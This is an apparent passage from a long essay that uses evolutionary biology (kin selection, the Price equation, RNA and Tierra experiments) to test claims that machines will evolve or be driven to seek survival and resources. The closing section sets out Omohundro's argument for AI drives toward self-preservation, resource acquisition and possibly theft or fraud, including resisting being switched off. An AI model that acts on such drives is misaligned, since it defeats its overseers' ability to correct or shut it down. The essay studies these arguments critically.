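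An animal can serve this goal without knowing about it. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, wrote that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to how closely it is related to them. He gave evidence from herring gulls. When the ethologist Niko Tinbergen put strange chicks among their broods, the parents accepted them for the first two or three days after hatching but drove them away by the end of the first week. Hamilton pointed out that chicks become more mobile during that week, which raises the risk of feeding a neighbour's chick. Noddies, a kind of tern, nest in trees, where chicks can't wander, and do not recognise their own young at any age. The gulls only need to learn which chicks are theirs to behave as though they were guarding their genes.

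### A goal that does not depend on content

Wings are for flying and webs are for catching insects, but in the abstract of *Replicators and Vehicles*, Dawkins says that asking what DNA is for is "the forbidden question", because DNA is not for anything. On his view, adaptations exist because they helped to preserve DNA.

A gene's effects therefore influence its spread only by changing how much it is copied. A gene that thickens an animal's fur, a gene that makes a bird feed her sister's chicks and a transposon that does nothing for its host can all become common, because their effects lead to more copies of them. Dawkins writes, in a summary reproduced in Quotables' *selfish gene summary* (2018), that these effects can be very indirect, provided that they eventually "feed back" on the replicator's success in getting copied. For example, a gene that makes a spider's silk slightly stickier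 spreads because the web catches more flies and the spider lays more eggs.

Even an animal's survival matters only as far as it helps copies of its genes spread. Hamilton discussed the biologist A. D. Blest's work on moths that had finished breeding. Some of the species are camouflaged, and a bird that finds one moth gets better at finding its neighbours, which may be the moth's relatives. Others are brightly coloured and taste bad, and a bird that tries one learns to avoid the rest. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts that camouflaged moths should die soon after breeding and brightly coloured ones should live on, and Blest found this difference in their lifespans. Hamilton thought that selection on life after breeding was generally weak. But if his interpretation is right, the same as-if goal of spreading genes produced early death in some species and longer life in others.

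The reasoning doesn't depend on what a replicator is made of or what it does, so people could apply it to things other than genes. In 1976 Dawkins applied it to culture, coining the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation. A rumour, for example, can spread because people enjoy repeating it, whether or not it is true. Researchers have since largely abandoned memetics as a way of studying culture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although other evolutionary approaches have adopted some of its ideas.

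The selection argument about machines has the same form. If machines meet the conditions for natural selection, we can predict that the common ones will behave as if they sought to spread, without knowing what anyone built them to do. Omohundro's argument also doesn't depend on what a machine is for, but it predicts that planners with different final goals will use the same means, whereas genes serve the same as-if goal by means as different as thick fur and an early death.

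### Objections to the gene's-eye view

Some critics say that natural selection acts on bodies, because a wolf kills a deer, not a gene. Dawkins agrees that bodies live or die as wholes, and in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* he says that the individual and the replicator are both units of selection, "but in different senses". Whether a deer escapes affects which genes become more common. Dawkins therefore accepts that bodies play a large causal role in selection, so for most adaptations the two sides can agree on the facts and differ only over how to describe them. The gene's-eye view has a clearer advantage with transposons and other genes that can spread even while they harm the body they are in.

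Critics also object that no gene builds an eye alone, and that most genes affect many parts of the body. Williams replied that swapping one version of a gene for another must still have some average effect on fitness across all the bodies in which it occurs. Dawkins used a rowing analogy to explain how selecting genes separately can produce genes that work well together. A coach tries out random crews from a mixed pool of English and German speakers, and keeps the rowers who are most often in winning boats. Crews that share a language row better. If most of the pool speaks English, a German speaker will usually slow the boat down, and the coach will end up with a crew of English speakers. The coach selects individual rowers who do well with the others available, not whole crews.

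Lewontin objected that DNA does not copy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that no biologist ever believed DNA could multiply on its own, but acknowledges that people often overlook the machinery that copies it. Dawkins's definition of a replicator requires only that copies of it are made, not that it makes them unaided. The fictional writer in Butler's Erewhon defended machines in much the same way, comparing them to flowers that need bees to reproduce.

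The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection does not need replicators. Tall parents tend to have tall children, so selection can make a population taller even though no child is a copy of a parent. For inheritance, Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents, and Godfrey-Smith treats replicators as a special case. If he is right, Dawkins was wrong to say that selection requires replicators, but Dawkins's account of genes can still be correct.

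Other critics object to treating genes as agents. The philosopher Mary Midgley thought that calling a gene selfish made no more sense than calling an atom jealous. Midgley (1979) also accused Dawkins of answering objections about real genes by retreating to a vague metaphysical category of "replicators". That charge is unfair to the general idea, since Williams had already defined the gene without reference to DNA in 1966. Her complaint about the word "selfish" is stronger, because readers can easily move from selfish genes to selfish people, although Hamilton's rule shows that one does not imply the other. Dawkins replied that he had defined selfishness by its effects and had said nothing about feelings.

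Godfrey-Smith called describing evolution in terms of agents and their agendas "Darwinian paranoia". According to the abstract of *Agential thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that the label was brilliant propaganda against a useful way of thinking, and that Godfrey-Smith had supported it with neither good examples nor an extended argument.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, asks whether treating an organism as an agent is scientifically useful or just another case of reading human traits into nature. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a cactus, which we can treat as an agent that grows spines as a strategy for survival. Okasha thinks this is justified when an organism's features work together towards a single goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. A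 cactus largely meets this condition, since its spines, roots and thick stem all help the same plant survive and reproduce.

By this standard, the case for treating a gene as an agent is strongest when the gene's effects work against the rest of the body. The review discusses the red fire ant, in which workers that carry a genetic variant kill queens that lack it and spare those that have it. The variant can spread even if the workers' other genes would do better with the queens alive. The workers' behaviour then makes more sense as the variant's strategy than as the ant's.

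Treating a gene or an animal as an agent can still mislead us about what it will do in new surroundings. Tinbergen found that herring gulls will sit on very crude imitations of eggs if the shape and colour are roughly right. An agent whose goal was to spread its genes, and who knew the eggs were fake, would leave. The gull stays because almost everything egg-shaped in its ancestors' nests was an egg.

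## When selection operates outside biology

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins asked whether any principle of biology would hold everywhere, as the laws of physics do. Life elsewhere might have a chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon, or ammonia instead of water, but he proposed that "all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities". He named the idea in his 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", which conjectured that life anywhere in the universe would turn out to have evolved by natural selection. He argued that selection is the only known process that could, even in principle, produce organs as intricate as eyes.

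Others have used the name for bolder claims. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a strong version, in which variation and selection explain every case of a system getting better at dealing with its surroundings. The immune system fits this well. The body makes many different antibodies more or less at random, and the cells whose antibodies happen to bind to an invader multiply. Human learning fits less well, because people can reject some options without trying them, as when someone who wants to cross a stream avoids a rotten log.

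Godfrey-Smith also sets out a moderate version, which he thinks is close to what Dawkins had in mind. In this version, selection must play a part somewhere in the history of every such system, but it can produce things, such as brains, that then make improvements by other means.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett argued that natural selection is an algorithm, and so might work in one material as well as in another. An algorithm, as a review in The New York Review of Books explains, is a procedure with rules so simple and exact that a machine and an intelligent agent will get the same result by following them. The material doesn't matter, just as long division gives the same answer in pencil or in chalk. No step requires understanding, and the procedure guarantees its result if it is followed without mistakes.

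Many processes other than selection have the first two features. Opening a can, for example, works with any can opener and takes little thought. Arguments about machines rely more on the guarantee of a result. Someone who says machines must evolve because they vary, compete and get copied is claiming that these facts are enough to ensure evolution. Whether they are enough depends on how we state the conditions.

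### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin's conditions are variation, differential fitness and heredity. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) defined heredity as a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations. This requires fitness itself to be heritable, which is stricter than necessary. If tall plants leave more seeds this year and their seedlings also grow tall, the population gets taller, even if height makes no difference to the number of seeds next year. Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents.

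Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, and said it could be cultural as well as genetic. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use will undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. He concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve".

Lewontin's clearest example outside living things came from the laboratory of the American molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman. The team mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added one RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, some of which replicated faster than the original. Ordinary RNA and one variant both doubled in one minute, but when the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes and the variant, which was resistant,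 took 2.0. If both kept doubling at those slower rates for an hour, the resistant variant would gain on the ordinary one by a factor of about 42,000. Lewontin warned, however, that biologists had almost no direct evidence for most of their claims about selection on units other than individual organisms.

The RNA variants differed in how quickly they made copies, which a simple count of offspring can miss. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines two types of cell that always split in two, one more quickly than the other. If one type splits every day and the other every two days, every cell has two offspring, but the first type doubles daily while the second grows by only about 41% a day, so the first type takes over. When generations differ in length, we have to compare copies per unit of time.

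### The Price equation

A population can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions and still not change. Suppose tall people have slightly more children than short people, but the children of tall parents tend to be a little shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel out.

George Price, an American who worked on population genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates them. Let z be the value of some trait in an individual, and let w be its relative fitness, the number of its descendants divided by the population's average. Then, from one generation to the next:

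change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

The first term is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term measures how far offspring depart from their parents. In this term, Δz is the average z of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own z, and E_w is the average over all parents, weighted by relative fitness.

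Suppose half of a population has a trait (z = 1) and half lacks it (z = 0). Carriers leave 3 copies each and the rest leave 2, so the average is 2.5 and the relative fitnesses (w) are 1.2 and 0.8. The average of w times z is 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6. Subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.1. If every copy is exact, the second term is zero and the trait rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since ten individuals leave 25 copies and 15 of them have the trait.

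Now suppose that one in five of the carriers' copies loses the trait, so only 12 of their 15 copies have it. For carriers, Δz is −0.2, so the second term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.12. The total change is 0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02, and the trait's frequency falls to 48 per cent although selection favours it.

The trait will not die out, however. It falls only until it reaches 40 per cent, and it would have risen if it had started below that level. When carriers are rare, nearly everyone leaves 2 copies, so carriers do better relative to the average. The trait disappears only if carriers' copies lose it at least a third of the time, because each carrier then leaves at most 2 faithful copies, no more than a non-carrier leaves.

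The equation gives the same result whether the cause is selection or luck. If a landslide buries more short plants than tall ones, the covariance between height and fitness is positive, even though height didn't affect which plants survived. A trait can also spread because it accompanies another trait that improves reproduction. Okasha suggested separating luck from selection by comparing an individual's actual number of offspring with its expected number. Godfrey-Smith replies that an individual can reach its expected number by accident, so the comparison doesn't reveal the cause. He counts a change as selection only if differences in the trait help cause the differences in reproduction.

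### Paradigm and marginal cases

Godfrey-Smith's later book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), covers the many cases that meet the conditions only partly. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines a Darwinian population as a collection of particular things that has the capacity to evolve by natural selection. Paradigm populations can evolve complicated adaptations, while marginal ones have the ingredients in a weaker form. He plots populations in a space with several dimensions, including the fidelity of heredity, the smoothness of the fitness landscape and how much success depends on intrinsic features.

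In a symposium on the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss what goes wrong when each dimension is low. Dennett explains that if copying fidelity is too low, adaptations are lost faster than they can accumulate. The example of the lost trait shows the same effect.

A fitness landscape is a map of possible designs in which height stands for fitness. It is smooth if similar designs have similar fitness. A slightly sharper eye is usually slightly more useful, so a population can improve its eyes in small steps. A guess at a password, by contrast, fails even if nine of its ten characters are right. On a landscape like that, selection doesn't favor designs for being close to a good one, so a population gets stuck on poor designs.

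Success depends on intrinsic features when individuals do well because of what they are like. Burian's review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* illustrates the opposite with twins, one of whom is killed by lightning. The survivor may have more children, but not because of any difference between the two. The cells of the human body are a less obvious example. They divide, mutate, and differ in how many descendants they leave. But whether a cell can have descendants in the next human generation depends on where it is in the body. A skin cell has none, while a cell that produces eggs or sperm may have many. The body's trillions of cells are therefore only a marginal Darwinian population. Godfrey-Smith thinks that the evolution of many-celled bodies largely stopped their cells from competing with one another, although cancer cells start competing again.

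Dennett admires this scheme but thinks it undervalues things that last without reproducing. His example is the student body of Tufts University. Students come and go each year, but the student body keeps some characteristics while gaining and losing others. He suggests that chemical networks could have changed in a similar way before anything could copy itself. Godfrey-Smith accepts that persistence can stand in for reproduction, but says it is less closely linked to the appearance of new kinds of things. Dennett objects that Godfrey-Smith gives no grounds for this.

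Godfrey-Smith's chapter argues that selection helps to create new things by multiplying the variants from which they can arise. Suppose creatures with the right earlier mutations need only one more to have an eye, and that mutation occurs once in a million copies. If there is only one such creature, its next offspring has a one-in-a-million chance of having the eye. If selection spreads the earlier mutations until such creatures have had a million offspring, the chance that at least one has the eye is about 63 per cent. A creature that persists without reproducing doesn't provide these extra chances.

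### Copying and competing without evolving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the Price equation outside biology in 2007. His post *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* begins with Perry Metzger's prediction that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. He thought there would be selection pressure wherever resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asks how much pressure there would be.

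Corporations compete, occasionally found new corporations, and go bankrupt. But much of a corporation's character comes from the people who run it, and a spin-off doesn't get a copy of its parent's chief executive. Suppose half of all firms have a useful habit and create 3 spin-offs each, while the rest create 2. If the habit depends entirely on who happens to run the new firm, half of the spin-offs will have it, whatever their parents were like. The covariance term is still 0.1. Spin-offs of firms with the habit lose it half the time, which contributes −0.3 to the second term, and spin-offs of the other firms gain it half the time, which contributes +0.2. The second term is therefore −0.1, which cancels the first, and the share of firms with the habit stays at 50 per cent.

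Partial resemblance changes this only a little. If 60 per cent of carriers' spin-offs have the habit, compared with 40 per cent of non-carriers', the share rises to 52 per cent in one generation. It then stalls at about 52.5 per cent, however long the competition lasts. Yudkowsky contrasts this with DNA, which he says is copied with about one error per hundred million letters. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations, and then another gene that depends on it can arise.

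Bankruptcy changes which firms we see. Suppose half of all firms have a certain habit, and 90 per cent of them survive a recession, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The share of firms with the habit then rises from 50 to 60 per cent among the survivors. Yudkowsky compares this to the stars. Those that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but new stars do not inherit the long life of the ones that remain. He argues that the complex features of corporations come mostly from the people who design them, and that bankruptcy explains only a little more.

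His nanodevices, molecular machines that build copies of themselves, have the opposite problem, because they could copy their instructions almost perfectly for thousands of generations. He cites a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions so that a single error would scramble all of them. Variants would then fail instead of spreading, so there would be almost no variation and the covariance would be close to zero.

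He imagines that an assembly fault still passes from parent to offspring and happens to help, so that a device copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. If we start with one device of each kind, they would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe after about three days, but the faster type's share would have risen from 50 per cent by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The devices would run out of material long before that, and further selection would then require many of them to die and make room for others.

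Yudkowsky's conditions for evolving complex adaptations therefore go beyond Lewontin's conditions for evolution. Characteristics and reproduction must both vary substantially, and the two must stay correlated. Heredity must be accurate over many generations, new individuals must often make up a large part of the population, and all this must continue through many rounds. The firms that reached 52 per cent did still evolve slightly by Lewontin's standard.

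One reader replied to Yudkowsky's post that simple changes can matter too. Suppose each nanodevice contains a circuit that stops replication, and a mutation breaks the circuit in one device's offspring. If the other devices stop at a million, the mutant's descendants will match them after about 20 doublings and outnumber them a thousand to one after 30. No complex adaptation has evolved, but the result could be disastrous. This reply seems right to me if the concern is the outcome rather than the mechanism, and it limits what Yudkowsky's argument can rule out.

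Other readers questioned his choice of unit. One cited the writer Eric Beinhocker, who argues that selection in an economy acts on business plans, which firms can copy from each other without founding new firms. Another doubted that people copy such plans accurately. If Beinhocker is right, corporations, like bodies, could be what Hull calls interactors, whose success determines which plans spread.

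### What to show before saying that machines evolve

Anyone who says that a class of machines evolves by natural selection should first say what the population is and what counts as a copy. For phones, the unit might be the individual handset, the model or the manufacturer's way of working, and each has a different history of reproduction. The claim then needs evidence on three points:

- The units differ in a trait, and we can measure the difference.
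- The trait helps to cause some units to leave more copies than others in a given time.
- New units resemble the ones they came from more than they resemble the rest, and changes in copying do not cancel the advantage.

Machines can change without selection. Suppose every phone model sells equally well and leads to one successor, and engineers make each successor's screen 5 millimetres wider. The average width rises by 5 millimetres, but the covariance is zero, so the whole change falls in the second term and comes from the engineers rather than from selection. If instead wider phones sell better and manufacturers base more of their new models on them, part of the change comes from selection, even though people design every model. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, and he treats human choice as one way selection can happen.

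Lewontin's conditions also don't specify how much a population can achieve. One mutation and a few dozen doublings may be enough to explain why most of the nanodevices lack a working off switch. Anyone who attributes an elaborate survival strategy to selection alone would also have to show accurate copying over many generations, enough variation, and a series of small steps that each brought some advantage. These are the standards by which to judge whether AI systems evolve.

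## Does selection always favour survival, resources and reproduction?

According to the selection argument, machines will seek survival, resources and reproduction, but natural selection does not favour all three in the same way. In the Price equation, fitness is the number of descendants, so a long life or stored food matters only through its effect on that number, which is sometimes negative.

### Living long or copying fast

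Suppose a population contains two types of replicator. The long-lived type makes 0.2 copies a day and dies at a rate of 0.01 a day, so its members last about 100 days on average. The short-lived type makes 1.0 copies a day and dies at a rate of 0.5 a day, so its members last about two days. A type's growth rate is its copying rate minus its death rate, which is 0.19 a day for the long-lived type and 0.5 for the short-lived one. In 20 days the long-lived type multiplies by e^3.8, or about 45, and the short-lived type by e^10, or about 22,000, so the ratio of short-lived to long-lived replicators grows by a factor of nearly 500.

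The faster-copying type comes to outnumber the longer-lived one even though its members leave fewer copies in a lifetime, 2 on average against 20, because its copies arrive sooner and start making copies of their own. Dawkins makes the same point in *The replicators*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, where he says that molecules that copy themselves once an hour will soon far outnumber molecules that do so once a week, even if the slower ones live much longer.

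Survival still has some value. If a variant of the short-lived type dies at a rate of 0.4 a day instead of 0.5 and copies as fast as before, its growth rate is 0.1 a day higher than that of the rest of its type. But if whatever protects it also slows its copying from 1.0 to 0.8 a day, its growth rate is 0.1 a day lower.

The result also depends on how the population stops growing. If space runs out, only some new copies find a place to live. The short-lived type then needs half of its copies to find a place just to replace its dead, while the long-lived type needs only one in twenty. At these rates, the long-lived type does better whenever fewer than about 61 per cent of copies find a place. If an experimenter instead keeps a flask from filling up by regularly pouring most of it away, both types lose the same share and the short-lived type keeps its whole advantage.

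Viruses that infect bacteria show a trade-off between survival and reproduction. De Paepe and Taddei (2006), in *Viruses' Life History*, compared 16 viruses of *E. coli* and found that those that multiply faster inside the bacterium stop being infectious sooner outside it. (The paper's abstract gave the correlation the wrong sign, which Taddei and De Paepe (2006) fixed in *Correction*.) According to Gross (2006), in *Success Comes at a Cost, Even for Phages*, biologists have demonstrated such trade-offs in a wide variety of organisms.

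Comparisons between species can mislead because the species may differ in other ways too. García-Villada and Drake (2013), in *Experimental selection reveals a trade-off between fecundity and lifespan*, therefore bred a single virus, Qβ, for speed. Qβ takes up to about 70 minutes to complete an infection. In three lines, they broke open the infected bacteria after 55 minutes and used the viruses that had formed by then to infect fresh bacteria. They did this for 26 rounds, and gave three control lines 80 minutes per round.

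After 25 rounds, the hurried lines multiplied 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as their ancestor. But when García-Villada and Drake left the viruses in warm broth without bacteria for six hours, a smaller share of the hurried viruses stayed infectious. The hurried lines outgrew the ancestor and the controls where bacteria were plentiful, but grew more slowly where bacteria were scarce and a virus had to last longer between hosts. García-Villada and Drake warn that the experiment was short and that later mutations might reduce the loss of lifespan.

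### Ageing and breeding once

Most animals deteriorate with age, although their bodies can heal wounds and replace cells. Part of the explanation is that few would live very long even if they did not deteriorate. Suppose accidents and predators kill one animal in five every year, whatever its age, and the survivors have the same number of young each year. Only about 11 per cent are alive after ten years. If the population is steady in size, animals on average have about 11 per cent of their young after that age.

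A gene that killed every carrier at the age of ten would therefore spread if it raised their yearly number of young before then by more than about 12 per cent. Williams proposed this kind of explanation in 1957, arguing that selection can favour genes that help early in life and do damage later.

Sockeye salmon breed once. They stop feeding as they return from the sea to fresh water, use up their bodies on the journey and the spawning, and die within weeks. Selection can favour this if it lets them leave enough extra offspring. In a simpler fish whose young breed after a year, a parent that survives to breed again adds as much to next year's breeding population as one offspring that survives to breed. A fish that saves some energy, has three such offspring and survives half the time contributes 3.5 breeders on average. A fish that puts all its energy into breeding, has four such offspring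 and dies contributes 4.

A salmon swimming upstream will dart away from a bear, because it has not yet spawned and selection has favoured fish that survived to spawn. Its death afterwards is a side effect of traits that selection favoured because they produce more young. The camouflaged moths that Hamilton discussed are stranger because, if he was right, their early death itself helps their relatives.

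### Lotka's principle

The best-known general argument that selection favours gathering resources comes from the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka's 1922 paper *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*. Lotka began from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things struggle above all for available energy, meaning energy they can use, such as sunlight or food. Lotka argued that organisms better at capturing this energy and directing it to the preservation of their species will increase at the expense of the rest. He also argued that if some energy is going unused, a species that can tap it will spread and so increase the total flowing through living things.

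Organisms can also increase the flow of energy by growing faster. Lotka gave the example of US food crops, which could then support about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested two a year instead of one, the same land could support twice as many people without more plants in the fields at any one time. He concluded that "natural selection tends to make the energy flux through the system a maximum", as far as the constraints on the system allow.

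Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, trace how Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton turned Lotka's idea into a "maximum power principle" and applied it to human economies. They acknowledge considerable confusion about what the principle means. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that Lotka's idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics".

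Because of physics, every organism needs energy, but an organism that takes in more energy won't necessarily leave more copies. Suppose one animal gathers 100 units of energy, uses 70 to stay alive and has 30 left for breeding, while another gathers 60 and uses only 20 to stay alive. If each offspring takes 10 units, the animal that gathers less has four offspring and the other has three. A hedgehog in winter gathers nothing for weeks. It lets its body cool and lives off its fat, because hunting the few insects about would use more energy than they supply.

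Lotka allowed for most of this. He stated his conclusion only for cases where usable energy and matter remain untapped, and in an addendum he wrote that where the supply is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that makes the most efficient use of what it captures. He also said he had yet to establish what "compatible with the constraints" meant, so it is unclear how much the principle rules out. In *Energy and Evolution*, Leigh Van Valen later proposed that selection maximises only the energy an organism uses for growth and reproduction. That version gives the right answer for the two animals, but it can still fail if one type needs less energy to make each copy.

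### What happened to RNA in a test tube

In the 1960s Spiegelman's laboratory showed how little a molecule needs in order to be copied. It used Qβ, a virus with genes made of RNA, which García-Villada and Drake later bred for speed. Inside a bacterium, this RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen if the RNA only had to multiply as fast as possible.

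They put a little of the viral RNA into a quarter of a millilitre of their usual mixture of copying enzyme and building blocks. After 20 minutes at 35°C they moved about a twelfth of the mixture into a fresh tube, and they continued this way for 75 reactions. They cut the reaction time in steps from 20 minutes to 5 to keep selecting for the molecules that multiplied fastest.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th transfer, the molecules were only 17 per cent of their original length. RNA formed 2.6 times as fast as at the start, measured by the amount of material, so new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast (2.6 divided by 0.17).

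Mills and colleagues had expected the RNA to shrink, because the enzyme copies a shorter chain in less time. The shorter length accounts for about a sixfold gain in copying speed, and they suggested that the rest came from the RNA working better with the enzyme. Random fragments of the viral RNA can't complete the copying process, so the successful variants must have kept the stretches that the enzyme needs.

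The evolved RNA could not reproduce outside the tube, because it had lost the sequences it would need to build a coat and infect a bacterium. Those sequences took time to copy, and they no longer helped it reproduce once the experimenters supplied the enzyme and moved the RNA from tube to tube. Tapeworms have similarly lost their gut, and absorb food that their host has already digested. Selection can remove an organism's means of providing for itself if something else provides for it, as the human attendants do for Butler's machines.

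Spiegelman's laboratory also tested scarcity. In *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) cut CTP, one of RNA's four building blocks, to 2 per cent of its usual amount for ten transfers and then to 1 per cent for another 40. At the lowest level, the resulting variant doubled in 1.16 minutes, while a variant selected for speed in a rich mixture took 1.81 minutes.

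The new variant did better than the earlier one when CTP was scarce, but Levisohn and Spiegelman found no significant difference between them in length or CTP content. It also did better when any of the other three building blocks was scarce, and they suspected that it altered the enzyme's shape so that the enzyme worked better when they were in short supply. I would hesitate to call this frugality, since each copy used as much CTP as before. But the 1967 variant, a sixth of the original length, did need far less material per copy, even though the experimenters had selected it for speed rather than economy.

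### Programs that lived off other programs

Selection in a computer has led programs both to lose abilities and to seize resources. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware. He started with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program's descendants competed for memory and processor time, which he compared to space and energy. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made many errors went sooner. Random changes to bits provided variation.

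Each program could write only in its own part of the memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' code. Parasites soon exploited this. The ancestor measures its length by looking for patterns that mark where it begins and ends, and another pattern marks the start of its copying routine. Changing one bit turns the mark for the copying routine into the mark for the end. A program with this change measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring have no copying routine. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but one near a complete program can run that program's routine to copy itself.

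The parasites had less to copy, so they did better than their hosts while hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could find no routine to run. This caused errors that moved them up the reaper's list, and the hosts recovered. Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance.

Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Selection had favoured the 45-instruction parasites for leaving out a copying routine they could borrow from other programs. Here it favoured a program that took processor time from others, and processor time was the main limit on how fast a program could reproduce.

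Programs descended from the same ancestor shrank or grew depending on how Ray shared out processor time. When he gave every program equal time, short ones had an advantage. According to the university's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. When he gave time in proportion to length, programs in his long runs stayed at around 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps of the simulation. Then, within a million or two steps, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over.

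### Reproduction and luck

Unlike survival and resources, reproduction is part of what "favour" means here. Fitness is an expected number of copies, so it is close to a definition to say that selection favours variants that leave more copies. Ray called the corresponding statement about genotypes "nearly tautological", but thought it was not empty because particular adaptations determine which genotypes leave more genes. We can't infer from the definition, for instance, that a program will do better without its copying routine.

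Selection does not always favour having as many young as possible. A bird that lays ten eggs but can feed only three chicks leaves fewer descendants than one that lays six and raises four.

A fitter type may still fail to become common when it has few members. Suppose the short-lived type in the earlier example starts with one individual. It makes copies at twice the rate at which it dies, so it has a one in three chance of dying before it makes any copy. Otherwise there are two individuals, and the line ends only if the descendants of both die out. If q is the chance that a line starting from one individual dies out, then q = 1/3 + (2/3)q². The solution that applies is q = 1/2.

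Despite its 500-fold advantage, the short-lived type dies out by bad luck half the time when it starts with one individual, compared with one time in twenty for the long-lived type. If the short-lived type starts with ten individuals, its chance of dying out falls to about one in a thousand. A low death rate therefore helps a new, rare type more than its growth rate alone suggests.

Chance can also make a type common when it has no advantage, even without a disaster such as a landslide. If two variants are equally fit, their numbers will drift up and down, and in a small population only one will eventually be left.

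Selection doesn't protect the population as a whole either. Two of Ray's communities died out after programs grew from about 400 instructions to somewhere between 700 and 1,400, while the rate of copying errors per instruction stayed the same. At one error per thousand instructions copied, near the high end of Ray's usual rates, an 80-instruction program is copied perfectly about 92 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-instruction program only about 37 per cent. Ray thought the long programs could probably no longer produce offspring like themselves. In one community, the last few programs that could still copy themselves had sterile offspring.

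Selection cannot favour reproduction where nothing makes copies. Dawkins's chapter treats the survival of the fittest as a special case of the "survival of the stable". His example of a stable thing is the Matterhorn, which has lasted long enough for people to name it. Like the long-lived stars in Yudkowsky's comparison, it lasts without passing anything on.

### A corrected statement

Natural selection favours heritable features that let a type leave accurate copies at a higher rate than the rivals present in the same environment. This holds on average, but chance can outweigh selection when a type has few members or its advantage is small.

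Selection favours survival when an individual can still make copies or help relatives, and when staying alive leads to more copies than the effort prevents. The benefit is greatest when new copies have trouble finding a place, or when a type has only just appeared. Selection favours gathering more resources when a shortage of them limits copying, and when the extra resources lead to more copies than the effort of gathering them prevents. If something else supplies the resources, selection may favour losing the ability to gather them.

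For machines, the prediction therefore depends on what limits their copying. If the limit is electricity, selection could favour designs that are good at getting it. If the limit is the number of people who want a copy, a design that resisted being switched off might leave fewer copies than one that was easy to switch off.

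## Survival and resources as means to almost any end

A machine design that nobody copies will disappear, however hard the last machine of that design tries to stay on. But that machine may still have a reason to try, because it can't carry out its plans once it is off. The decision-theoretic argument is about this kind of reason.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, set out most of the argument, and he put it more directly in *The Basic AI Drives*. It has four premises:

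1. The system has a utility function, so it prefers some futures to others.
2. It predicts what will follow from each action open to it, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.
3. If someone switches it off, the future will usually be worse by its own standards than if it had kept running.
4. With more matter, space, time and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), it can bring about futures that it prefers.

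It follows that the system will act to stay on and to gather resources, unless its utility function gives it a stronger reason not to. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro described four drives that almost any goal would produce:

- Efficiency means doing the same tasks with fewer resources. A designer of bodies who could improve the whole by taking space from the lungs and giving it to the heart should do so until no further change helps, and a system that can redesign itself would treat its own parts in the same way.
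- Self-preservation means avoiding futures in which someone turns the system off or erases its code. A weak system might scramble its stored energy with a secret key, so that a stronger one would gain more by trading with it than by conquering it.
- Acquisition means gathering more resources. Omohundro suggested that a chess machine might want to build a spaceship, because space is where the resources are.
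- Creativity means looking for new ways to reach the system's goals.

In another talk that year, Omohundro said that a system will also consider theft and fraud unless someone carefully defines the proper ways to acquire resources.

### Circular preferences

In 2007 many approaches to AI did not use an explicit utility function. Omohundro argued that a system able to understand and rewrite its own program would end up with one anyway, because it would remove its vulnerabilities. He used "vulnerability" to mean anything that makes a system waste resources, judged by its own standards.

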